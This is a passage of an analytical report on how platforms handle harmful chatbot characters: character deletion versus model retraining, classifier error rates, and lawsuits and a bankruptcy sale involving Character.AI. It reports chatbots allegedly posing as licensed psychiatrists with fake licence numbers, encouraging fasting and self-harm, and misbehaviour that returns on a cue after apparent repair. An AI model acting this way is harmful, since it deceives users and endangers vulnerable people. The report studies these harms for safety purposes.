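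One way to check whether a patch is piecemeal is to test it on cases it wasn't designed for. Let the transfer ratio be:

T = (fall in harm on new cases) / (fall in harm on the cases used for the patch)

Suppose Coach Brandt's platform trains its model not to praise fasting. On conversations like those in the training data, the rate of harmful replies falls from 30% to 6%. On new conversations, where users talk about "making weight" or skip meals as a punishment, it falls only from 28% to 25%. T, the second drop divided by the first, is 3/24, or about 0.13. The model has mostly learned to avoid the word "fasting". If the rate on new conversations had fallen to 8%, T would be 0.83, and the training would have weakened the tendency behind the harmful replies.

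By the same measure, deleting Coach Brandt has a T of zero for every other character. Even a narrow patch does better, because it also protects the ballet teacher's users as long as they use the expected words.

Later updates can also undo a fix. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new training, and the April update upset a balance that earlier versions had kept. If a fix has a 95% chance of surviving each update, it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving all five. A company with 40 separate fixes would then expect to lose about nine a year. The 95% is a guess, but there is evidence that the risk is real. Fine-tuning on role-play can weaken safety, and Dubiński and colleagues found misbehavior that returned with the right cue after repairs that had seemed to work. Steering a model's activations, as in the persona experiments, avoids retraining but needs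 the same checks.

Some problems with model updates are easier to manage than a stream of new characters, because a company decides when to update its model but not when users publish characters. It can keep the test for every past fault and run them all before each release, as software engineers do. Those tests will still miss new faults, which is why OpenAI should have given more weight to its expert testers' unease.

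### Comparing the measures

The table compares deletion with the broader measures. Speed is how long a measure takes to reach users after the company decides on it.

| Measure | Reach | Speed | Side effects | Reversibility | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character level: deletion | One character | Minutes | Its users lose it, sometimes with their chats | Easy if the company keeps the definition | Many news reports, few measurements |
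| Service level: system prompt | Every conversation that uses it | Hours | Can change the tone everywhere, and the model may ignore it | Very easy | Companies' own accounts |
| Service level: filter | Every reply it checks | Immediate, once built | Blocks harmless replies | Very easy | Error rates from tests, not from live use |
| Service level: age limit | One age group, all characters | About four weeks at Character.AI | Cuts off attached users and misjudged adults, and moves some people elsewhere | Easy, though users may not return | Company statements and interviews |
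| Model level: return to an earlier version | Every conversation on that model | About a day for GPT-4o | Loses the update's improvements | Easy while the company keeps both versions | OpenAI's own account |
| Model level: retraining | Every conversation on that model | About a month for Character.AI's under-18 model | Changes harmless characters and can add new faults | Easy if the company keeps the old weights | Good laboratory experiments, no public before-and-after test on a platform |

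## When is removing a single character the right remedy?

Deleting a character is enough if the harm is confined to that character. Some characters are harmful because of whom they depict or what they are for, regardless of what the model writes for them.

### The Jennifer Ann Crecente character

Jennifer Ann Crecente was an 18-year-old high school senior in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father, Drew Crecente, started a nonprofit in her name to prevent teen dating violence and set up a Google Alert for any mention of her. On 2 October 2024, the alert led him to a Character.AI character with her name and yearbook photo. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that the character had already been used in at least 69 chats.

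The character's page described a friendly expert on video games and journalism. Jennifer was not an expert on either, but her uncle, Brian Crecente, had founded the gaming site Kotaku. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), her father thought an AI-generated biography might have mixed them up. He never chatted with the character, and he said the errors were beside the point; he was looking for "a big flashing red stop button".

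He asked the company to delete the character, keep its records of who had uploaded it, and stop anyone from using his daughter's name or likeness again. He received an automated reply with a case number. That morning his brother also complained on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers. An hour and a half later, the company answered that it had removed the character for breaking its rules on impersonation.

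Deletion was the right remedy, but it came late. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Washington Post that a company shouldn't wait for someone who has been hurt to complain before removing what its own rules forbid. Drew Crecente similarly told Loh that most families don't have a journalist with a large following to speak for them.

A safer model would not have helped. Even if all 69 chats were polite and accurate, the character would still have used a murdered girl's name and face without her family's permission. The earlier formula for a character's harm, nᵢ × rᵢ, counts only harmful conversations, so it needs another term:

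Hᵢ = eᵢ + nᵢ × rᵢ

Here eᵢ is the harm that comes from the character's existence, and rᵢ is the share of conversations that contain harm. Deleting the character removes both, while retraining can lower only rᵢ.

A blocklist also works better for Jennifer Crecente than for Harry Potter, whom the model can play from a description alone. The model probably knows very little about her, so a copy without her name and photo would hardly be her, and software can search for both.

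### Other harm that deletion removes

Impersonating a living person can cause the same kind of harm, often mixed with harm from the replies. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025) summarizes a ParentsTogether test in which characters imitating Timothée Chalamet, Chappell Roan and Patrick Mahomes talked about sex, self-harm and drugs with accounts registered to teenagers. Deleting the Chalamet character ends the impersonation, but an invented character on the same model might still have the same conversations. Copyright is simpler. An Elsa character can still infringe Disney's rights even if its replies are harmless, which explains the bulk removals of Warner and Disney characters.

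Characters written to sexualize children are the most serious case. Graphika searched five platforms in January 2025 and found more than 10,000 of them, nearly all on Chub AI, a site where people share character definitions. Creators had openly labelled them, so the site could have found most of them with a search. Chub AI later told eSafety that it had no trust and safety staff. People can download many of these definitions and run them on other models, so changing one platform's model would not stop their use elsewhere. Deleting the definitions at least stops the site from distributing them.

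Hateful and violent extremist characters were much rarer. Graphika found no more than 50 on any of the five platforms. Its searches probably missed some, but a moderator could review 50 characters in a little over eight hours, at ten minutes each.

### Speed, cost and traffic

Removing a character requires no training run and takes minutes once a moderator has decided to do it. It also has little effect on people who use other characters. By contrast, after Character.AI made service-wide changes, 404 Media's reporter had never seen a user base so uniformly upset. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that broad restrictions can also push young users toward lightly moderated apps.

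The relief that removing a character gives an identifiable victim doesn't depend on how many people used it. Thalen, in *AI company allowed user to generate interactive character based on murdered teen*, contrasts the Crecente character's 69 inquiries with the 20 million or more that popular characters receive. Removing a character with so little use makes no measurable difference to how common harm is on the platform, but it mattered a great deal to Crecente's family.

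Where the harm does come from conversations, deleting a few characters can achieve a lot because traffic is so concentrated. In Kieserman and colleagues' figures for Character.AI, half of the 1,468 popular characters, or 734, had at least 28.8 million messages each, for a total of at least 21 billion. The less popular half of all the characters they collected, about 2.9 million, had at most 733 messages each, for a total of at most about 2.1 billion. The top group therefore had at least roughly ten times as many messages. A platform could have people review all 734 characters in that group, and deleting a harmful one would affect more conversations than deleting thousands of obscure ones.

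### Can a classifier pick out the characters to delete?

Human reviewers can't read millions of character pages, so Wei and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict which characters are less safe. The classifier uses traits such as personality, occupation and relationship to the user, which a language model extracted from each character's public details. It also uses the character's popularity and whether the platform allows the character to produce adult content, but it doesn't use conversations.

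The researchers labeled characters "unsafer" if their unsafety score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. They left the characters in between out of both training and testing because they considered either label acceptable for them. This makes the task easier than it would be on a real platform, where the classifier would have to judge every character.

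The best of six algorithms achieved an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (P, how many flags are right) with recall (R, how many unsafer characters the classifier catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Wei and colleagues don't give either for the classifier, but with an F1 of 0.81, neither can be below 0.81 / (2 − 0.81), or 68%. Their classifiers for each type of harm did worse, with a best F1 of 0.75 for security threats, 0.59 for adult content and 0.56 for defamation. At 0.59, precision or recall could be as low as 42%.

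The table shows what such errors would mean for the 2.1 million characters whose English greetings Lee and Joseph analyzed. I assume that the characters' scores follow a bell curve, that precision and recall are both 81%, and that the test set had the same mix of safer and unsafer characters as the platform. Nobody has tested the classifier on borderline characters, so I also assume that it flags 30% of them.

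| Group | Characters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafer | 333,000 | 270,000 |
| Borderline | 717,000 | 215,000 |
| Safer | 1,050,000 | 63,000 |
| Total | 2,100,000 | 548,000 |

Only about half of the flagged characters would be in the unsafer group. If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would lose 63,000 safer-than-average characters and keep 63,000 of the least safe. If the test set instead had equal numbers of safer and unsafer characters, the same F1 would mean that the classifier wrongly flags about 200,000 safer characters.

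The labels are also relative to the platform's average. On a platform with an average unsafety score of 65%, a character that gives unsafe answers to 60% of the questions counts as safer. If the company halved every character's score by retraining the model, about a sixth of the characters would still count as unsafer.

Wei and colleagues suggest using the classifier for specific warnings, search filters and advice to creators while they are writing a character. Mistakes in these uses do less harm than mistakes in deleting characters. The classifier could also help moderators decide which characters to review first. It would probably have missed the Crecente character, whose page described someone friendly and knowledgeable.

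### A test for sorting cases

When a moderator finds a harmful conversation, rerunning it twice can help show where the harm came from. The first run puts the same character on another model, and the second puts a neutral character on the original model. Both runs should keep the original user messages, system prompt and filters. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) uses the same logic to compare personas: if two characters differ only in persona, the persona must explain any difference in their behavior.

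The neutral character should be a companion with a name and no strong traits. A general assistant would be a poor comparison because role-play itself can weaken refusals.

The table shows the share of conversations that turn harmful for four hypothetical characters, each on a different platform. All the figures are invented.

| Character | Its own model | Another model | Neutral character on its own model | Source of harm |
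|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting buddy who urges users not to eat | 80% | 70% | 5% | Character |
| Boyfriend who supports plans to skip meals | 36% | 5% | 33% | Model |
| Coach Brandt, who praises fasting | 33% | 3% | 5% | Combination |
| Con artist who explains real frauds | 75% | 50% | 30% | Both |

The fasting buddy is harmful on both models, while the neutral character rarely is. Graphika found that people in online eating disorder communities had made real characters like the fasting buddy to encourage one another. The platform should delete the character and check what else its creator has published.

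The boyfriend character becomes almost harmless on another model, and a neutral character on its original model is nearly as harmful as the boyfriend. Deleting the boyfriend would achieve very little, so the company should retrain or replace the model. The two neutral romantic characters that Juneja and Lomidze tested on Character.AI may be a similar case, but nobody has tested them on another model.

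Coach Brandt is harmful only when he runs on his current model. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with a disagreeable personality, which was about four times as unsafe on Qwen3.5 27B as on Llama 3.1 8B, while the neutral personality was rarely unsafe on either. Deleting the coach, rewriting his definition or moving him to the other model would each stop most of the harm he does. Before choosing a remedy, the moderator should test a few other strict characters. If only the coach praises fasting, deleting him is enough. If the ballet teacher and the drill sergeant also praise it, the company should retrain the model.

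The con artist case calls for both deleting the character and changing the model. Neutral characters still give harmful answers in 30% of conversations if the company only deletes him, and he may still give them in half of his conversations if it only changes the model. The other model might have the same fault, though, so it is worth testing the neutral character on it too, and trying more than one alternative model.

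#### How a combination can cause harm

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, ran an experiment close to this test. They froze 40 stories partway through and let six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, they compared its action with what the same model did without the persona, knowing only the character's name, location and memories. They describe the probability of an action as proportional to a product:

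probability of an action ∝ (how strongly the persona calls for it) × (how willing the model is to produce it)

This can explain Coach Brandt's figures. Suppose that with a neutral character, his model's odds of praising a fast are 1 to 20, or about 5%. His definition multiplies those odds by ten, making them 10 to 20, or 33%. On a model with odds of 1 to 300, the same definition would make them only 10 to 300, or about 3%. Neither the definition nor the model would cause much harm without the other.

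In *ANIMASK*, the model's default action was already one the persona would accept at about three-quarters of the decision points, and the persona changed the outcome at fewer than one in five. The experiment measured how forcefully characters acted, not how much harm they did. Still, when a character acts in keeping with its definition, a moderator shouldn't assume that the definition caused the action.

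Whether the model or the persona matters more also depends on the behavior. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured posting behavior in simulated groups. When four models took part, the model explained 31.7% of the variation and the persona only 5.6%. In Li and colleagues' safety test, by contrast, personality accounted for about 72% of the variance. A platform therefore has to run the test on the particular harm reported.

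#### Running the test

With 100 conversations per run, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 33% from 5% but not 36% from 33%. Some of the conversations should be long. In *Persistent Personas?*, a persona made models more willing to comply with harmful requests mainly at the start of a conversation, so a test with only short chats could overstate the character's effect. The test should also include some harmless requests, because the models with a persona refused these more and more often as the conversation went on.

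The same runs could show whether a false claim to be a doctor comes from a character's definition or from the model. No such test is needed when a character's existence causes the harm. Testing characters that sexualize children would also generate more of the material the platform is trying to remove.

### Dark fiction for adults

Wei and colleagues point out that unsafe behavior isn't always bad in fiction, and that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. Adults read novels about murderers, and some want to talk to one in a story. On this view, a platform shouldn't delete a vampire or mob boss character just because it scores badly on a safety test.

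Models already struggle to play villains. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) found that every model tested played immoral characters worse than moral ones. In *ANIMASK*, the models' continuations were flatter and cooler than the authors' own, and only seven of 240 ended with a character achieving a goal. Most often the characters kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited. Making a model more cautious could worsen its portrayal of every villain on a platform, while deleting one villain leaves the others unchanged.

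But a villain doesn't need to give real criminal advice. A con artist can boast about the widow he ruined without giving the user a script that would work on a real one. He can be cruel, lie and threaten people within the story. Some of the villains that Wei and colleagues tested did give usable criminal advice. A platform could train the model to leave out workable instructions whichever villain it is playing, and it would then need to delete fewer villains.

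It isn't clear how well a model can learn this distinction without becoming dull. One encouraging sign is that caution doesn't affect all dark behavior equally. In *ANIMASK*, when a persona called for crossing a line, for example by force, threats or deception, characters played by five of the six models did so about 80% of the time.

Users can also bring a real problem into a story. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, one character offered to step out of its role if the user's problem was real. A villain could do the same for a user who seems to be planning a real crime or is in danger, then return to the story if the problem was only fiction.

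The case for dark fiction rests on adults choosing to take part. It doesn't cover children, or people like Drew Crecente, who never opened the chat.

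## What have courts and state authorities asked companies to change?

Drew Crecente wanted one character removed, and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, removed it without a lawsuit. The families and states that have sued the company have mostly asked for broader changes. They blame the design of the app or the underlying model and want safeguards that cover every character.

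Many of the claims against these companies are still allegations. A complaint gives one side's account. Early in a case, a US judge assumes this account is true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy if the plaintiff proved it. If the parties then settle, the plaintiff never has to prove it.

### Whose content is a reply?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, an online service isn't legally the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not the platform, even if the platform leaves the post up after a complaint. Copyright is an exception because of the notice-and-removal rule described earlier. Both rules treat an upload as a separate item that belongs to the person who posted it. A platform that sees its characters as uploads of this kind will naturally respond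 to a complaint by deleting the character.

A chatbot character fits this picture only in part. Section 230 doesn't cover content that a company helped to make, because it defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A character's replies come partly from the creator's definition and partly from the company's system prompt and model. The creator wrote the character's public description, including any false claim in it that a real person committed a crime, but may never have thought of an accusation that first appears in a reply.

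Neither product liability law nor consumer protection law depends on who wrote a particular chatbot character. Product liability law concerns what the company made. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. Consumer protection law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising an unsafe service as safe.

Suppose the user whom the Coach Brandt chatbot praised for fasting sues the platform. If the court treats the chatbot's replies as its creator's content, her claim probably fails, and the platform can choose whether to delete the chatbot. If the court treats the app as a product, she can argue that a better filter or model would have prevented the praise.

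### Defects in the app and ideas within it

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Google had licensed the company's language model and rehired the founders. The lawsuit tested the argument that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which of her claims could go ahead.

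Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months of downloading it at 14. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also with characters presented as a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist". She also alleged that user-made characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, although the creator's text influences them. The court assumed all of this was true for its order.

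Florida applies strict liability only to products, and the standard legal examples are tangible things like cars and water heaters. Courts usually refuse to call words or ideas products. In one case the judge cited, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. Her product claim failed because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. But in 2022, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product after a driver hit someone. The injured person's claim concerned the app's design, which had allegedly distracted the driver, rather than any idea in the app.

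The Florida court sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. It treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. It treated as design her complaints that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. The court reasoned that the conversations may have hurt Sewell, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible. It therefore let the product claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, but not from ideas or expressions within it.

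Most of these defects require changes to the service. Age checks and content settings apply to the whole app, and a reporting tool mostly helps moderators find characters to delete. The chatbots' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and insisting they were real people, could come from the model's training.

The court didn't decide whether a model's tendency to go along with suicidal plans would be a defect or expression. There are good arguments for calling it a defect, since it is in the weights, which the company controls, and for calling it expression, since it reaches users only as words.

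The ruling on Google came closest to treating the model as a cause. A company that supplies a part can be liable if building that part into the finished product makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and helped build it into the app. The alleged defect was that the model seemed so human that Sewell read too much meaning into its words. The court allowed this claim to continue, so it accepted that at least one trait of a model could make an app defective if Garcia proved her account.

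Her negligence claim also survived. The court accepted that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they could control that risk. That reasoning fits measures aimed at the model well, since only the company can retrain it. The only claim the court rejected outright was for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Are a model's replies protected speech?

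The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. The court agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a sales ban on behalf of young male customers.

However, the court was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the replies were speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The court wanted them to explain why the comparison held, especially how the model's output expresses ideas. It cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The Florida court thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example, but it did not rule that the output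 could never be speech.

If other courts adopted this view, ordering a company to retrain its model might raise fewer free-speech problems than ordering it to delete a character, because a person wrote the character's text but nobody chose the model's replies word by word.

In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman argues that strings of words are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is. He also calls the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. In his view, an app's design is part of its developer's expression, so courts may have no power to order some of the fixes plaintiffs want.

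Goldman's main example was mandatory age checks, which he thought the First Amendment ruled out "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling weakens his example, although companion apps are not pornographic websites.

His objection is stronger when the alleged defect is in the model. A plaintiff can show that an app lacks age checks without quoting any replies, but she has to quote them to show that a model encourages self-harm. She could answer the objection by treating the defect as a rate, such as the share of harmful replies that Juneja and Lomidze measured. Her claim would then concern how the model behaves across many conversations rather than the message of any one reply. A court could still decide that the rate is just a count of protected statements.

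In June 2025, Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the free-speech question immediately, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights in US free-speech case* (2025). The company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, as Levy reported in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (2026).

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether Google shared responsibility. The May 2025 order shows how one judge would distinguish design from content, but other courts don't have to follow it.

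### One false psychiatrist or all of them?

Pennsylvania and its medical licensing board sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 over a user-made character called Emilie. Levy writes that a state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including one described as a "doctor of psychiatry". According to a summary of the case by the law firm Dechert, Emilie allegedly offered to carry out psychiatric assessments and claimed seven years of practice. When the investigator asked whether she had a license in Pennsylvania, she allegedly said she did and gave a false license number. By mid-April, users had interacted with her more than 45,000 times, according to the complaint.

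Pennsylvania wants the court to order the company to stop its chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The order would cover every character on the platform, but only this one kind of behavior. Deleting Emilie would not be enough to comply if other psychiatrist characters made the same claims.

Such an order would let the company choose the method. It could delete every character with "doctor" in its title, but that would remove harmless hospital dramas and miss a boyfriend character who claims to be a doctor halfway through a chat. It could filter the model's output for claims to hold a license. It could also use the system prompt or further training to get the model to admit that it has no license when someone seriously asks.

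The best choice depends on where the false claim came from. Emilie's creator may have written that she was a psychiatrist, and the model may have invented the license number. The neutral-character test described earlier could help distinguish between these sources.

Character Technologies defends itself by pointing to its disclaimers. It told the Associated Press that users should treat everything characters say as fiction and shouldn't rely on them for professional advice. Dechert explains that, by the company's reasoning, a user who knows an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. But even with the same disclaimer in every chat, the model can contradict it in the next reply, as the Emilie chatbot allegedly did when the investigator asked about its license.

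New York's state senate passed a bill on 26 May 2026 that would prevent chatbot operators from avoiding liability just by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The bill would allow penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have already restricted the use of AI to provide mental health services.

Pennsylvania's claims don't appear to have led to a finding against the company by October 2026. State attorneys general still presented the case as an allegation in a court filing that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a report on a small blog.

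### Kentucky's case against the model

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2026), the state's attorney general puts more blame on the model than Pennsylvania does. He alleges that the company controls the model's architecture, safety filters, training and reinforcement learning, and that harmful replies come from this system rather than from users. He therefore argues that Section 230 doesn't apply. The complaint cites a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article which concludes that Section 230 probably doesn't protect AI-generated content.

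The attorney general also blames both training on "vast, uncurated" internet data and filters that react only after harm has occurred. He cites a pro-anorexia character that a reporter tested on an account registered to a 16-year-old. The character recommended a severe diet and up to 90 minutes of intense exercise a day. The platform showed a warning only after this advice, and the conversation continued.

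The complaint also describes the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. It cites a *60 Minutes* report that she chatted extensively with 10 to 20 characters and mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times, and that the app did not notify her parents or get help. If that is right, deleting any one character would have left her with at least nine others. A crisis safeguard on her account could have applied to all of them.

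These are allegations, and the public version of the complaint blacks out some of the supporting conversations. The complaint also combines problems with very different remedies: missing age checks, false statements about safety, weak filters and a badly trained model. Each could break consumer law, but the complaint doesn't estimate how much harm each caused.

The attorney general wants restitution, civil penalties and an order requiring the defendants to "durably fix" the product so that it is safe in future. A court would need to turn this into instructions that the company could follow. It might require a particular safeguard, such as an age check, or set a maximum rate of harmful replies on a fixed test. A required safeguard is easier to check, while a maximum rate would let the company choose between retraining, filtering and deletion.

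Kentucky's penalties are up to $2,000 for each willful violation and up to $25,000 for each violation of a court order. Their effect depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a character has 500 harmful conversations with people in Kentucky. If the character counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $2,000, and the company has little reason to do more than delete the character. If each conversation counts, the maximum is $1 million, or $12.5 million if the conversations violate a court order. The company would then have a strong reason to lower the rate of harm across all its characters.

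The complaint also criticizes the company's own reforms. In December 2024, Character.AI strengthened the disclaimers on characters that called themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors but kept the characters. The attorney general argues that children can get around the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s by entering a false birthdate. The ban is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it at any time.

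### Laws written for chatbots and online services

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to the company that operates the service. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users in crisis to help.

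At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly encouraging sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

Deleting one character can't satisfy these duties, because they apply whichever character a user opens. But most of the duties concern the service rather than the model, so an operator could follow the suicide procedure without retraining a model that tends to agree with users' plans. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made, but that number alone, like the counts in transparency reports, won't show whether users are safer.

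In November 2024, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, explained that the act covers services where users create chatbots and share them with others. What these chatbots write counts as user-generated content, just as people's posts do.

The British act treats the characters' replies as users' content. Section 230 would protect a platform from liability for such content, but the British act requires the platform to assess the risk of illegal content, design its service to reduce that risk and remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it. If children are likely to use the service, the platform must also protect them from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A British platform therefore can't assume that deleting reported characters is enough.

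### Safeguards that a buyer could reverse

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale gets the business without most of the seller's debts and legal claims. People with claims over past conversations would generally have to seek payment from the old company.

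Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general raised concerns about a sale with the bankruptcy court. On safety, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that the limits on minors' use were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. The blog Bot Mutiny reports that the states had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before the bankruptcy, and it lists the conditions they would want a buyer to meet. The table shows the level at which each condition would work.

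| Condition for a buyer | Level |
|---|---|
| Remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers | Character |
| Check ages without relying only on the birthdate a user enters | Service |
| Restrict minors' open-ended chats | Service |
| Provide safeguards for users in crisis | Service, possibly model |
| Train models on chats only as far as users and parents validly agreed | Model |
| Let users delete their data before a sale | Privacy only |
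| Stop misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human | Company statements, possibly model |

None of the conditions on this list would require the buyer to test or retrain the model for safety. The condition about training protects users' privacy, but it could make safety work harder. Real conversations like Coach Brandt's would help a company teach its model not to praise fasting, but many users may never have agreed to let their conversations be used this way. The company could use simulated conversations instead, as Liao and colleagues did for their filter.

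The company held its auction on 1 December. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winner, with a bid worth over $32 million for the brand, website, apps and AI models. Disney, which had demanded the removal of its characters a year earlier, won a non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

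The models are the part of the sale that matters most for safety. Characters and chat histories would move to the new owner so that users can continue where they left off, and the underlying models would keep generating the replies. The buyer would inherit any harmful tendencies in those models, along with the ability to fix them, which an owner of the characters alone would not have.

The terms of the sale exclude under-18s' accounts and the associated data. But the states argue that the company probably classified many minors as adults. Its records showed about 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. If minors held 5% of the other 19.5 million, almost a million of their accounts could go to the buyer. Excluding accounts also doesn't undo any past training on teenagers' chats.

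The buyer says it is committed to the existing safety standards, but outsiders have little to judge it by. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder disclosed by late November was formed one day before Character.AI picked it. The company's losses could also put safeguards at risk, because a new owner may look for savings in moderation, safety testing or the model itself. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash part of the winning bid, $24.7 million, would cover about three months of losses at that rate.

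The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The earlier bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe suggests that they could win some conditions. When 23andMe sold its customers' data in 2025, several states agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). A promise about a model's behavior would be harder to write into a sale than a deletion right, because it would need a test, a limit and someone to check the results.

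Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the Character.AI sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. If he approves it, the company expects to hand over the platform around the end of the month. The buyer could then reopen unrestricted chat to teenagers or switch every character to a cheaper model, unless the judge's order or a law requires it to keep the current safeguards.
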